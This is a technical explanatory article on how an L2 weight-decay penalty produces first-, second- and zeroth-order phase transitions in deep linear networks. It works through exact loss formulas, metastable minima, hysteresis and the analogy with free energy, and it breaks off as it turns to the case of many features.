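# Zero-temperature first-order phase transitions as a model of sudden changes in trained neural networks

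## What a first-order transition at zero temperature is

A first-order phase transition at zero temperature is an abrupt switch from one lowest-energy state of a system to another when an outside parameter passes a threshold. The lowest energy itself changes continuously through the switch. Physicists have applied such ideas to artificial neural networks for decades, because training a network is also a search for a minimum. Since 2022, researchers have also looked for these switches in networks with several layers. A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and the outside parameter in this newer work is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Part of the comparison with physics is mathematically exact, and part is a loose analogy.

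### Training as minimisation

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through successive layers. Adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what each layer does. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of them downhill on some measure of how bad the network is. The basic measure is the error E, for instance the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. Practitioners commonly add a penalty on large weights, which discourages solutions that fit accidents of the training data. If w stands for the list of all weights and ‖w‖² for the sum of their squares, the regularised loss is

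ℓ(w, β) = E(w) + β‖w‖².

The number β is the penalty strength, also known as the L2 or weight-decay strength. At β = 0 only the fit to the data counts. At very large β the best choice is the trivial solution, with every weight at zero and an output that ignores the input. The central quantity in what follows is the lowest loss that any choice of weights can reach at a given β:

L(β) = the minimum of E(w) + β‖w‖² over all w.

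Physicists call β a control parameter, a quantity that someone sets from outside. The number of training examples is another. An order parameter is a summary quantity that differs between two kinds of solution. Here we use the squared norm ‖w‖² of the best solution as one.

### Free energy and the order of a transition

Melting ice is an everyday example of a first-order transition. The stable form of water at a given temperature T and pressure P is the one with the lowest Gibbs free energy, G = U − TS + PV, where U is the internal energy, V the volume and S the entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements the form allows. Just below 0 °C at ordinary pressure, ice has the lower G. Under enough pressure, liquid water has the lower G because it takes up less room, so the ice melts and the volume drops by about 8 per cent. The two forms have equal G at the melting point, so the lowest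 G is continuous there. But its slope with respect to pressure, which is the volume, jumps. The entropy also jumps, which is why melting absorbs latent heat.

Paul Ehrenfest turned this observation into a classification in 1933. *A Look Back at the Ehrenfest Classification* (Sauer, 2016) recounts that he was responding to a strange feature in the specific heat of liquid helium near 2.19 K, which looked like a phase transition but involved no latent heat and no change in volume. Ehrenfest proposed sorting transitions by which derivative of the free energy jumps. *Continuous and discontinuous realizations of first-order phase transitions* (2026) still calls a transition first order if at least one first derivative is discontinuous, and second order if all first derivatives are continuous but some second derivative is not. The helium transition itself later turned out not to fit the scheme,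 because the specific heat there diverges instead of jumping. The scheme works well enough for a function of one variable such as L(β), and Ziyin and Ueda (2022) adopt it directly in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, where a network has an nth-order transition at a point where the nth derivative of L is the first to be discontinuous.

At zero temperature the term TS drops out of the Gibbs free energy, leaving G = U + PV. The regularised loss has the same form, with the error in place of the internal energy U, β in place of the pressure P, and the squared norm in place of the volume V. Raising β favours solutions with small weights, just as raising the pressure favours the compact form of a substance.

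Papers differ in which physical quantity they compare the penalty to. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) compares it to an external magnetic field, which amounts to much the same thing. Ziyin and Ueda identify it with the entropy term of a free energy, which makes β proportional to a temperature, although their derivation takes the temperature itself to zero. This can be confusing, because entropy counts arrangements, whereas ‖w‖² is a property of a single solution. The choice of label does not affect the mathematics of L(β), and below, "temperature" never means β.

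### A minimum over straight lines

For a fixed set of weights, the error and squared norm don't depend on β, so the regularised loss is a straight line in β, with the error as its intercept and the squared norm as its slope. Every possible set of weights gives one such line, and L(β) is the height of the lowest line at each β.

Without knowing anything more about the network, we can show that L is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, and continuous. It is concave because the loss of any solution at a β between β₁ and β₂ is a weighted average of its losses at β₁ and β₂. Those losses are at least L(β₁) and L(β₂), so L(β) is at least the same weighted average of L(β₁) and L(β₂). L is continuous because raising β by δ raises L by at most δ times the squared norm of the solution that was best at β. Ziyin and Ueda prove this continuity for networks of any finite depth and point out that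 it also holds for ordinary nonlinear networks.

Where a single line forms the lower edge, the slope of L is the slope of that line:

dL/dβ = ‖w*‖², with w* the best solution at β.

Because L is concave, this slope never increases as β rises, so the best solution's norm shrinks or stays the same, and its error grows or stays the same. L has a kink where two lines with different slopes are both lowest. As β rises past that point, the best solution switches from the one with the larger norm to the one with the smaller norm. Solutions with equal norm and equal error, such as two copies of a network that differ only in the numbering of their units, share the same line, so ties between them produce no kink.

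For example, suppose solution A has error 0.10 and squared norm 10, and solution B has error 0.30 and squared norm 4. A fits better, but B has a smaller norm.

| β | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | A |
| 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.380 | A |
| 0.033 | 0.433 | 0.433 | tie |
| 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.500 | B |

The lines cross at the equal-loss point, where 0.10 + 10β = 0.30 + 4β, which gives β* = 0.2/6, or about 0.033. The lowest loss is continuous there, with a value of 0.433, but its slope drops from 10 to 4 and the error of the best solution jumps from 0.10 to 0.30. Since the two losses are equal at β*, the rise in error equals β* times the fall in squared norm, here 0.033 × 6 = 0.20.

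In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) raised β step by step in a small network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) and saw the error jump. They attribute seeing a jump rather than a kink to the training algorithm's discrete steps. Discrete steps may well shift where the jump occurs, but the kink is in the lowest loss, and the error would jump even for a perfect minimiser.

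The argument so far leaves open whether a given network has a first-order transition. That depends on the shape of the trade-off between error and squared norm. If each solution is a point on a plot of error against squared norm, the points that cannot be improved in one respect without loss in the other form a curve, known in optimisation as the Pareto front. Minimising E + β‖w‖² finds where a line of slope −β, raised from below, first touches this curve. *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (Seoane and Solé, 2015) worked out the consequences for any two competing targets. If the curve bulges towards the line everywhere, the contact point slides along it as β changes, and the solution changes smoothly. If the curve has a cavity, the line touches both edges of the cavity at one particular slope, and the contact point jumps from one edge to the other, which is a first-order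 transition. A second-order transition occurs where the curve ends at a finite slope, because the contact point slides to the end without a jump and stays there.

Solutions inside the cavity never become optimal. Suppose a third solution C has squared norm 7 and error 0.22, which makes it smaller than A and more accurate than B. Its loss at β* is 0.453, above the 0.433 of the other two, and at every other β either A or B still has a lower loss than C. If C's error were 0.18, it would lie below the straight line joining A and B, and the single jump would split into two smaller ones, at β = 0.027 and β = 0.040. *PINNverse* (2025), a paper on fitting differential equations with networks, concludes more generally that no choice of positive weights can reach points on non-convex stretches of the front. Whether a network's trade-off curve has such a cavity depends on the data and, as the exact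 theory shows, on the network's depth.

### Why the temperature has to be zero

Temperature enters when a system does not sit in its lowest state all the time. In statistical physics a state with energy ℓ occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−ℓ/T), so at low T nearly all the probability falls on the lowest state. For the two solutions above, the free energy is

F(β) = −T ln[exp(−ℓ_A/T) + exp(−ℓ_B/T)].

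As T approaches zero, the larger exponential dominates, and F becomes the smaller of ℓ_A and ℓ_B. Ziyin and Ueda take the same limit over all possible weights and recover F = L(β). The regularised loss describes a system at zero temperature in the sense that F depends only on the height of the minimum, not on the number of solutions near it or random motion between them.

At any T above zero the kink disappears. The probability of finding solution A is

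p_A = 1 / (1 + exp[6(β − β*)/T]),

where the 6 is the difference in squared norm. The slope of F is the average squared norm, 10p_A + 4(1 − p_A), and it glides from 10 to 4. Most of the change, from p_A = 0.88 to p_A = 0.12, happens between β* − T/3 and β* + T/3. With T = 0.01 this is the stretch from 0.030 to 0.037, and with T = 0.001 it is ten times narrower. In general the width is about 4T divided by the difference in squared norm. Exactly at β* the free energy lies T ln 2 below the common loss of the two solutions, which rounds off the corner.

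Adding more solutions does not bring the kink back, because a finite sum of exponentials is a smooth positive function of β, and its logarithm is therefore smooth too. The same holds for the integral over all weights of a finite network at any β above zero. Water has a sharp transition at 0 °C because it has an enormous number of molecules. The difference in free energy between ice and liquid grows with that number, so the width of the crossover shrinks towards zero. At positive temperature, a true kink exists only for an infinite system, and *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* accordingly defines Ehrenfest's classes through singularities of the infinite-volume free energy. A finite network can have a true kink only in the zero-temperature limit, so to have a kink at positive temperature, a theory of networks needs some quantity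 that goes to infinity, such as the number of units per layer.

### When the jump happens

L(β) describes the best solution at each β, but training may not find that solution. Gradient descent moves downhill and stops at whichever local minimum it reaches, a point from which every small step increases the loss. When two such minima exist at the same β, the one with the higher loss is metastable, and the increase in loss needed to leave it is the barrier.

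A made-up error with a single weight displays all of this in whole formulas. Let E(w) = 1 − 3w⁴ + 2w⁶ and write N for w². The error is 1 at w = 0 and falls to 0 at w = ±1. Setting the derivative of E + βN to zero gives either w = 0 or

β = 6N(1 − N).

For β between 0 and 1.5, this equation has two solutions. The larger N is a local minimum and the smaller is the top of the barrier. They meet at N = 0.5 when β = 1.5 and vanish together. Physicists call β = 1.5, the limit of stability of the non-trivial minimum, the spinodal. The trivial solution w = 0 has a loss of exactly 1 and is a local minimum at every positive β. The two minima have equal loss at β* = 1.125, where the non-trivial minimum has N = 0.75 and an error of about 0.16.

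Suppose the system starts at w = 1 with β = 0, and β rises slowly. The loss alone does not determine when the solution jumps, so we also need a rule for which minimum the system occupies. *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (Fernández and Fort, 2009) describes the two standard rules, which come from catastrophe theory. Under the Maxwell convention, the system always occupies the global minimum. It jumps at β = 1.125, where the squared norm falls from 0.75 to 0 and the loss is 1 on both sides. Under the delay convention, the system stays in its minimum until that minimum disappears at β = 1.5. By then its loss has risen to 1.25, and it drops to 1 at the jump. A discontinuity in the loss that training reaches is therefore consistent with the theorem that L is continuous, and is a sign that the run had been following a metastable minimum.

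The delay rule leads to hysteresis, meaning that the state at a given β can depend on the direction of the sweep. When β decreases again after the jump, the system stays at w = 0, which is still a local minimum, as β falls past 1.5 and 1.125 to zero. At β = 1, the squared norm is 0.79 on the upward sweep and 0 on the downward sweep, with the same data and loss function. This example has no return jump at any positive β, but other systems have a second limit of stability and a closed loop. Fernández and Fort study a model of vegetation under grazing in which, for a carrying capacity of 7.5, the formulas put the collapse at a grazing rate of about 2.02 and the recovery at about 1.71. The equal-stability point is between them, near 1.91. Under the Maxwell rule, both sweeps would jump at that point, so there would be no loop.

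Noise-free descent follows the second rule. Ladewig and colleagues say that when their linear networks are trained deterministically, a model that settles in a local minimum stays trapped there, so where it ends up depends on where it started. The zero-temperature free energy suggests the first rule because it picks out the global minimum, but that formula describes a system with unlimited time to explore, and the time needed to cross a barrier grows without bound as T goes to zero. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026), the equal-loss point lies strictly below the limit of stability for linear networks with three or more layers of weights, which makes a hysteresis loop possible. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) also notes that the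 observed jump typically comes at a larger β than the equal-loss value, by an amount that depends on learning rate, algorithm and initialisation.

Real training contains noise, which could push the behaviour back towards the first rule, as it often does in ecosystems. *Predicting catastrophic shifts* (2015) places the expected transition of a noisy, spatially extended system close to the Maxwell point, because a patch of the better state can form and spread into its neighbours. A network has no obvious counterpart to neighbouring patches, so it is doubtful that noise acts this way in training. Experiments are needed to determine whether noise can carry the whole network over a barrier.

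The barrier also needs its own name, because Ziyin and Ueda use "latent heat" both for the jump in the penalty term at the transition and for the push a model needs to leave a local minimum. In the one-weight example, the jump is 1.125 × 0.75, or about 0.84, and the push is 0.125 at the same β. Only the jump resembles latent heat in physics, which is a difference between two phases and does not measure the height of the barrier between them.

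### Predictions, and a distinction about time

The model makes four predictions that experiments can check:

- The lowest loss over all solutions is continuous in β and has a kink at the transition.
- The squared norm of the best solution falls at the kink and its error rises, and the two jumps satisfy the relation ΔE = β* × Δ‖w‖² in size.
- On at least one side of the equal-loss point, both solutions exist as local minima at the same β, so that different starting weights can lead to different results.
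- If training follows the delay rule, sweeps with rising and falling β jump at different places.

The first two concern global minima, which no experiment observes directly. Ziyin and Ueda approximated them in a nonlinear network by training it from initial weights of three sizes and keeping the lowest loss at each β. The last two concern what training does and are easier to test. A jump in a single upward sweep of β is weaker evidence, because a steep but smooth change looks the same when the steps in β are coarse.

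All four predictions compare finished trainings at different settings, and L(β) does not include time. Many of the sudden changes that attract attention in machine learning happen within a single training run at fixed β. The loss in such a run can plateau for a long time and then drop sharply without any transition in β. In the standard example, given by Ladewig and colleagues, a linear network trained without a penalty and started near zero passes through a series of saddle points, where the loss is flat but still has a way down. It stays near each one for a long time, then moves quickly to the next. Ladewig and colleagues describe their own transitions in β as a static version of this process, because the same features of the data shape both.

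The two kinds of jump can also be linked more closely. A first-order transition creates metastable minima, and a run that starts in one may stay there for a long time before escaping. Ersoy and Wiesner propose this as an explanation of grokking, the late and abrupt rise in test accuracy of some networks. They attribute the delay to the escape rather than to the transition itself. The training curve alone can't show that a second, lower minimum exists at the β in use or that the run was in the higher one before it jumped, and a claim of this kind needs evidence of both.

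## Exact theory for one feature: why depth decides whether the change is a jump

Linear networks are the simplest setting for checking whether the trade-off between error and squared norm has a cavity. A linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. Extra depth therefore doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes the squared norm needed to produce a given output, which is enough to turn a smooth transition into a jump.

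Ziyin and Ueda proved this in a 2022 preprint, which the journal *Physical Review Research* published in 2023 under the title *Zeroth, first, and second-order phase transitions in deep neural networks*. They treat networks with a single output number and count depth by the number of hidden layers, D, so a network with n weight matrices has D = n − 1. If x is the input, y the target and E[·] an average over the training data, their theorems give one result for each depth:

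- With no hidden layer, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty, L(β) is smooth at every positive β and there is no transition.
- With one hidden layer there is a second-order transition at β = ‖E[xy]‖, the strength of the correlation between input and target.
- With two or more hidden layers there is a first-order transition at some positive β, for which they have no general formula.
- With infinitely many hidden layers there is a zeroth-order transition at β = 0, meaning that L itself is discontinuous there.

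The proofs build on *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022), which found the form of every global minimum up to one unknown number. Ziyin and Ueda also prove that this number, essentially the norm of the last layer, is an order parameter. Minimising a loss in that one variable gives the same L(β) as minimising over all the weights.

### A quadratic penalty against a higher-order signal

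A chain with one unit per layer is enough to show why the orders differ. Its weights are w₁ to wₙ, and it multiplies its input x by their product s, the learned strength. The input has variance 1 and the target is ηx, where η is the strength of the feature to be learned, so the error is (η − s)².

The penalty depends on the individual weights as well as on s. For a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights have the same size σ, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The best solution therefore has s = σⁿ, and its loss, apart from the constant η², is

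L(σ) = σ²ⁿ − 2ησⁿ + nβσ².

With D hidden layers, the three powers are 2D + 2, D + 1 and 2. Ziyin and Ueda get the same powers from what they call a mean-field analysis, which replaces each weight matrix with one number. For a single feature and noiseless units, this replacement is exact, and wider layers give the same formula.

The penalty is quadratic at every depth because it is a sum of squares. The middle term, which measures the benefit of matching the target, comes from a product of n weights, so its order rises with depth. Near σ = 0 the lowest power dominates:

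- For n = 1 the signal term is linear and outweighs the penalty, so some learning always pays.
- For n = 2 both terms are quadratic, and the sign of η − β decides between them.
- For n = 3 or more the penalty is the larger term close to zero, however small β is, so the trivial solution is always a local minimum.

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, use an equivalent form without the individual weights. For n matrices, penalising the squared weights has the same effect on the learned function as adding nβ|s|^(2/n) to the error. With one matrix, this is the familiar βs². With two, it is 2β|s|, which has a corner at zero. With three, it is 3β|s|^(2/3), which is infinitely steep at zero, so a very small amount of learning always increases the penalty more than it reduces the error.

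The same comparison gives the shape of the trade-off curve. For η = 0.8 and squared norm N, the lowest possible error is (0.8 − √N)² with one matrix, (0.8 − N/2)² with two and (0.8 − (N/3)^(3/2))² with three. The one-matrix curve is infinitely steep at N = 0, so no finite β reaches that point. The two-matrix curve has a finite slope of −0.8 there, which is the condition for a second-order transition. The three-matrix curve starts out flat and then bends downwards, forming the cavity that produces a jump.

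### One and two matrices

With one matrix, the best learned strength is s = 0.8/(1 + β), which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. The function L(β) = 0.64 − 0.64/(1 + β) is smooth, with no jump in any of its derivatives.

With two matrices, the loss is σ⁴ − 2(0.8 − β)σ² + 0.64. Its minimum is at σ² = 0.8 − β, so the learned strength decreases linearly with β and reaches zero at β = 0.8. Below that point L(β) = 0.64 − (0.8 − β)², and above it L(β) = 0.64. The first derivative of L is 2(0.8 − β) below the transition and falls continuously to zero, while the second derivative jumps from −2 to 0.

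This case has no competing minima. When β is below 0.8, the trivial solution is a saddle point, because increasing both weights together lowers the loss. Above 0.8 it is the only minimum. A slow sweep of β follows the same curve in either direction. Ziyin and colleagues show that the threshold equals the strength of the correlation between input and target for any width and any amount of noise in the hidden units.

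### Three matrices

With three matrices the loss is

L(σ) = σ⁶ − 1.6σ³ + 3βσ², plus 0.64.

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ = 0 or

β = 0.8σ − σ⁴.

As in the one-weight example, this equation has two positive solutions for small β: the larger is the learned minimum and the smaller is the top of the barrier. To find the equal-loss point, set σ⁶ − 1.6σ³ + 3βσ² to zero as well, since both minima must then have the loss 0.64. Combining the two conditions gives σ³ = η/2 = 0.4, and therefore

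β* = (η/2)^(4/3) = 0.295.

As β rises through this value, the learned strength of the best solution drops from 0.4 to 0, its squared norm drops from 1.63 to 0, and its error rises from 0.16 to 0.64. The error increases by 0.48, which equals 0.295 × 1.63, in agreement with the general relation for a kink.

The learned solution survives for longer as a local minimum. It disappears where 0.8σ − σ⁴ reaches its highest value, at σ³ = η/4 = 0.2, which gives the limit of stability

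3(η/4)^(4/3) = 0.351.

| β | Best s, one matrix | Best s, two matrices | Best s, three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.727 | 0.700 | 0.687 |
| 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.557 |
| 0.29 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.409 |
| 0.30 | 0.615 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |

At weak penalties the three columns are close together, and nothing in the third gives away that a jump is near.

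Two later proofs, which use different methods, agree with these numbers. Kamber and Parhi show that the product of the weights at the global minimum is unique except when the target has one particular size. With three matrices, that size is the equal-loss point, where products of 0 and η/2 give the same loss.

A minimum of the one-variable loss in σ could in principle be a saddle point once all the weights can move separately. In *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) settle this by classifying every point where the gradient vanishes, for matrices of any width. They find that the larger solution is a true local minimum and the smaller one is a saddle. Their condition for the two to merge also gives 0.351 in this example. For two matrices, they cite an earlier proof that every point where the gradient vanishes is either a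 global minimum or a saddle, so metastable minima first appear with three matrices.

### Sweeping β up and down

Suppose gradient descent without noise starts from the learned solution at β = 0, and β then increases slowly. The learned strength falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at the equal-loss point, but the weights do not jump to zero there. The strength keeps falling to 0.2 at the limit of stability, where the loss is 0.72. The learned solution then disappears, the weights go to zero and the loss drops to 0.64.

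A network that has collapsed to zero does not recover when the penalty is lowered again. Ziyin and colleagues proved that with two or more hidden layers, zero is a local minimum at every positive penalty strength, and the loss there curves upwards by the same amount in every direction. The input–output correlation does not affect this curvature, because the signal term is at least cubic in the weights. A run at zero therefore has no downhill direction to follow, even at values of β where the learned solution has a much lower loss.

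However, this trapping is easily broken when the penalty is weak. For small β, the barrier lies at σ ≈ β/η, and its height above the trivial solution is about β³/η². At β = 0.1, the position is 0.13 and the height is 0.0016. At β = 0.01, they fall to 0.0125 and less than two millionths. In a real downward sweep, a small disturbance could therefore restore learning at some positive β, and that value would depend on the size of the disturbance. This dependence is a question for the experiments on noise-driven escape.

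The width of the basin around zero also affects whether training starts inside it. Ziyin and colleagues estimate the basin's radius for general networks and compare it with standard initialisation schemes, which draw small random weights without regard to the task. When the correlation between input and target is weak, the basin can be wide enough to contain the initial weights. They used one such scheme to initialise nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, then trained them on artificial tasks of varying signal strength. For weak signals the networks stayed at the trivial solution, whereas linear regression always learned something.

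### More layers, and the zeroth-order limit

Ladewig and colleagues give both thresholds for any number of matrices. With input variance 1, the equal-loss point is

β* = η^(2−2/n) (n − 2)^(1−2/n) / (n − 1)^(2−2/n).

The learned strength just before the jump is η(n − 2)/(n − 1), and at the limit of stability it is exactly half of that. For η = 0.8 the formulas give:

| Matrices | Equal-loss point | Limit of stability | s at equal loss |
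|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.295 | 0.351 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.275 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.243 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.194 | 0.711 |

As depth increases, the jump happens at a smaller β and becomes larger, and the learned solution is only metastable over a wider range of β. The equal-loss point tends to zero as η²/n, but the limit of stability tends to η²/4, which is 0.16 here. A very deep linear network could therefore keep a feature under a penalty many times stronger than the penalty at which forgetting the feature starts to lower the loss.

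Infinite depth gives the zeroth-order transition. At any fixed β above zero, a product of n weights that is not close to zero incurs a penalty of about nβ. This penalty grows without bound as n increases, so the trivial solution is eventually best and the loss is 0.64. At β = 0 there is no penalty and the loss is 0. Ziyin and Ueda point out that physics has no such transitions and call them unique to deep learning.

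Two conditions limit that conclusion. The first is how the penalty scales with depth. Kamber and Parhi divide the penalty by the number of matrices, so the relevant constant is λ = nβ. The threshold in λ is 0.884 with three matrices and 0.677 with ten, and it tends to η² = 0.64 as the number grows. In this limit any learning adds a penalty of λ, so the lowest loss is the smaller of λ and 0.64. It is continuous in λ but has a kink at λ = 0.64, which makes the transition first order. The discontinuity in the lowest loss therefore arises from holding the penalty on each weight fixed while the number of layers grows.

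The other condition concerns noise. The general model of Ziyin and Ueda includes random noise in the hidden units, like that from dropout, a training method that switches units off at random. If the noise in each unit has variance v and each layer has d units, their one-variable loss at β = 0 is E[y²] minus (d/(d + v))^D times the improvement available to linear regression. For fixed width and any positive v, this factor tends to zero as D grows, so the loss at β = 0 approaches that of the trivial solution too, and the discontinuity vanishes. The discontinuity remains if the noise is zero or the layers widen fast enough with depth. Ziyin and Ueda's example of a true discontinuity lets the noise go to zero.

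The same factor explains a difference between the two theories at finite depth. Ziyin and Ueda note that network size affects the first-order transition, whereas the formula from Ladewig and colleagues does not include width. A wider layer averages out more of its noise, so width enters the one-variable loss only through the ratio v/d, and the two theories agree when there is no noise.

### Numerical checks

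Ziyin and Ueda trained linear networks with zero, one and two hidden layers at many values of β. With no hidden layers, which is linear regression, there was no transition. With one hidden layer, the order parameter fell smoothly to zero near β = 0.45, close to the theoretical value for their data. Just below that point, it was proportional to the square root of the distance from it. With two hidden layers, the penalty term jumped from a finite value to zero near β = 0.15.

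They had no formula to compare the 0.15 with, but the later results provide one. For a feature of strength 0.45 with input variance 1 and noiseless units, the equal-loss point is 0.137 and the limit of stability is 0.163. The observed value was read to only two digits, so it can show only that the jump lies between these points, where it should be if training sometimes stays in a metastable minimum.

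A separate experiment gives more direct evidence of coexisting minima. Ziyin and Ueda trained a network with two hidden layers from random weights with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01. Training tended to reach the learned solution from the larger weights and the trivial solution from the smaller ones. Over a wide range of β, one of the two starting points led to a minimum that was not the global one. In the one-feature example, the edge of the basin moves from σ = 0.13 at β = 0.1 to σ = 0.40 at the equal-loss point, so the same starting weights can be outside the basin at one β and inside it at another.

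Networks with tanh units, whose output is smooth and nearly linear near zero, had transitions of the same order as linear networks of the same depth. Ziyin and Ueda warn that the theory may fail for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, because these networks are not differentiable at zero.

The comparison of powers suggests that this worry is less serious than it seems. In a ReLU network with n weight matrices and no additive constants, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2ⁿ, just as in a linear network. Close to zero, weights of norm r can therefore reduce the error by at most some constant C times rⁿ, while they add a penalty of βr². For n of 3 or more, the penalty exceeds the reduction in error whenever r is below (β/C)^(1/(n−2)). A learned solution that is best at some β must have at least this norm, so its norm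 cannot shrink continuously to zero, and the transition to the trivial solution must be a jump. The argument needs no derivatives, but it does not determine where the jump occurs or whether other transitions come before it.

Ziyin and colleagues report that when they raised the penalty, ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, fell to the level of a trivial model on the CIFAR10 set of small photographs, while linear regression never did. This fits the prediction that deep models have a trivial phase, but it is weak evidence about the order of the transition, because a network with one hidden layer also collapses, though smoothly.

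### A penalty of higher power

If the jump comes from a quadratic penalty competing with a higher-order signal, raising the penalty's order should remove it. Ziyin and Ueda propose replacing ‖w‖² with ‖w‖^(D+2), the lowest integer power that leaves no trivial phase. In their experiment with this penalty, the trivial phase did not appear even at very large β.

In the three-matrix example, the new penalty is ‖w‖⁴ = 9σ⁴. Near σ = 0 this is smaller than the cubic signal term, so the trivial solution is no longer a minimum. The learned weight satisfies σ³ + 6βσ = 0.8, which has a positive solution at every β. But at β = 1 that solution is σ = 0.133, and the learned strength is only 0.002. The network has technically learned the feature, but its output is almost zero. Ziyin and Ueda note that zero remains a saddle point that training takes a long time to leave.

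The cubic penalty ‖w‖³ lies between the two, with signal and penalty of the same order. In this example it gives a smooth decline that ends at a finite β, as the quadratic penalty does with two matrices. The transition is therefore a jump if the power of the penalty is lower than the number of matrices, continuous if they are equal, and absent if the power is higher.

Ziyin and Ueda also apply the result to posterior collapse, a failure in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian method uses data to update a prior distribution over weights into a posterior distribution. In a collapse, the posterior equals the prior, so the model has learned nothing from the data. A squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and the trivial phase is then the range of β in which the most probable weights are all zero. This is a possible cause of collapse, but the two are not equivalent, because a posterior can peak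 at zero and still differ from the prior in its spread.

### Temperature, pressure or field

Each physical name for β brings expectations with it. Ziyin and Ueda reach the temperature reading from a distribution in which weights w have a probability proportional to

exp(−E(w)/T − ‖w‖²/(2v₀)),

where v₀ is the variance of a Gaussian prior. Multiplying the exponent by −T gives the regularised loss with β = T/(2v₀). For a fixed prior, a higher temperature does mean a larger β. The log-density of the prior then plays the part of an entropy, since it measures how much room the prior leaves around a given set of weights.

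A second argument for this reading is that the loss with two matrices resembles a free energy in Landau theory, a standard description of continuous transitions, but the resemblance does not single out temperature. For a magnet with magnetisation m, Landau theory gives a free energy of the form a(T − T_c)m² + cm⁴, where T_c is the critical temperature and a and c are positive constants. The loss, σ⁴ + 2(β − η)σ², has the same form, with β in place of T and η in place of T_c. Landau theory also predicts the square-root growth that Ziyin and Ueda measured. But the coefficient of the quadratic term can depend on pressure or chemical composition as well.

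The temperature interpretation fails for the number of solutions, which has no influence when T and v₀ go to zero together. We can check this in the linear network. Ladewig and colleagues show that with one hidden layer and one learned feature, the best solutions form a sphere in weight space whose dimension is one less than the number of hidden units, while the trivial solution is a single point. If β controlled a real entropy, widening the layer would add learned solutions and shift the transition, but in a noiseless network the threshold does not move. Raising β also favours the trivial solution, which has the fewest equivalent versions, whereas raising a temperature favours states with many equivalent versions.

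Ladewig and colleagues interpret β as an external field on the basis of symmetry. In a network without a penalty, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the error unchanged. The penalty removes this rescaling symmetry and leaves only rotations and sign changes, much as an applied field removes some of the symmetry of a magnet. The slope of L(β) is also the squared norm, just as the slope of a magnet's free energy with respect to the field is its magnetisation, up to a sign.

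This reading holds if "field" means any outside quantity that multiplies a property of the state. An ordinary magnetic field also favours one direction of magnetisation over the opposite one, which smooths out the continuous transition of a simple magnet. The penalty depends on squared weights, so it favours neither sign, and the second-order transition with two matrices stays sharp. Pressure is a closer match because it multiplies a volume, which is never negative and has no direction.

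### Latent heat and the barrier

The choice of name also affects the meaning of "latent heat", which Ziyin and Ueda use for both the jump in the penalty term and the barrier. In the three-matrix example, where both can be calculated exactly, the penalty term jumps by 0.48 at β* = 0.295, but the barrier is only 0.043 high, measured from either minimum.

The barrier and the jump also behave differently as β changes. The barrier falls to zero at the limit of stability when measured from the learned solution, and as β approaches zero when measured from the trivial solution. The jump of 0.48 occurs only at the equal-loss point and is the same along any path between the two solutions.

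In physics, "latent heat" refers to the jump, not the barrier. In *Latent heat estimation with machine learning* (2024), for example, a trained network sorts configurations of the Potts model, a generalised magnet whose elements can each take one of several states, into ordered, mixed and disordered phases. The sorting gives estimates of the critical energies and the latent heat for 10 and 20 states, without using a barrier. If β is a temperature, the jump of 0.48 is the temperature times the change in entropy, which is the definition of latent heat. If β is a pressure and the true temperature is zero, the 0.48 is work done by compression, and the latent heat is zero.

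The barrier interpretation comes from an experiment in which Ziyin and Ueda started networks at zero weights and added random noise to gradient descent. The loss fell steadily with one hidden layer, but with more layers it first rose slowly and then dropped sharply. They suggest interpreting the height of the peak as the latent heat. The rise is good evidence that the networks were leaving a local minimum, but its height is an unreliable measure of the barrier. In a bowl-shaped minimum, noise of effective temperature T raises the average loss by about T/2 for every weight it perturbs, so in a network with many weights, part of the rise would occur even if the network could not leave the minimum.

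## Exact theory for many features: a sequence of jumps

A network with several outputs usually has more than one feature to learn. Ladewig and colleagues extend the one-feature theory to linear networks with any number of inputs and outputs. Under certain conditions the problem separates into independent copies of the one-feature problem, and raising β removes the features one at a time.

Let W be the product of the network's n weight matrices. The error depends on the data only through the covariances of the inputs with each other and with the targets. A singular value decomposition splits the input–target covariance into features. Each feature pairs one direction in input space with one direction in output space, and its strength η measures how strongly the two vary together. For example, if the inputs were weather readings and the targets were crop yields, one feature might link overall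 rainfall to overall yield.

### The penalty balances the layers

Many sets of weights give the same W. In a chain with one unit per layer, the penalty for a given W is smallest when all the weights have the same size. For matrices, this generalises to the balance condition W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀW⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ for every pair of neighbouring matrices. Under this condition, all the matrices have the same non-zero singular values, and the output directions of each matrix line up with the input directions of the next. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, prove that the balanced weights have the smallest squared norm among all weights that give the same W.

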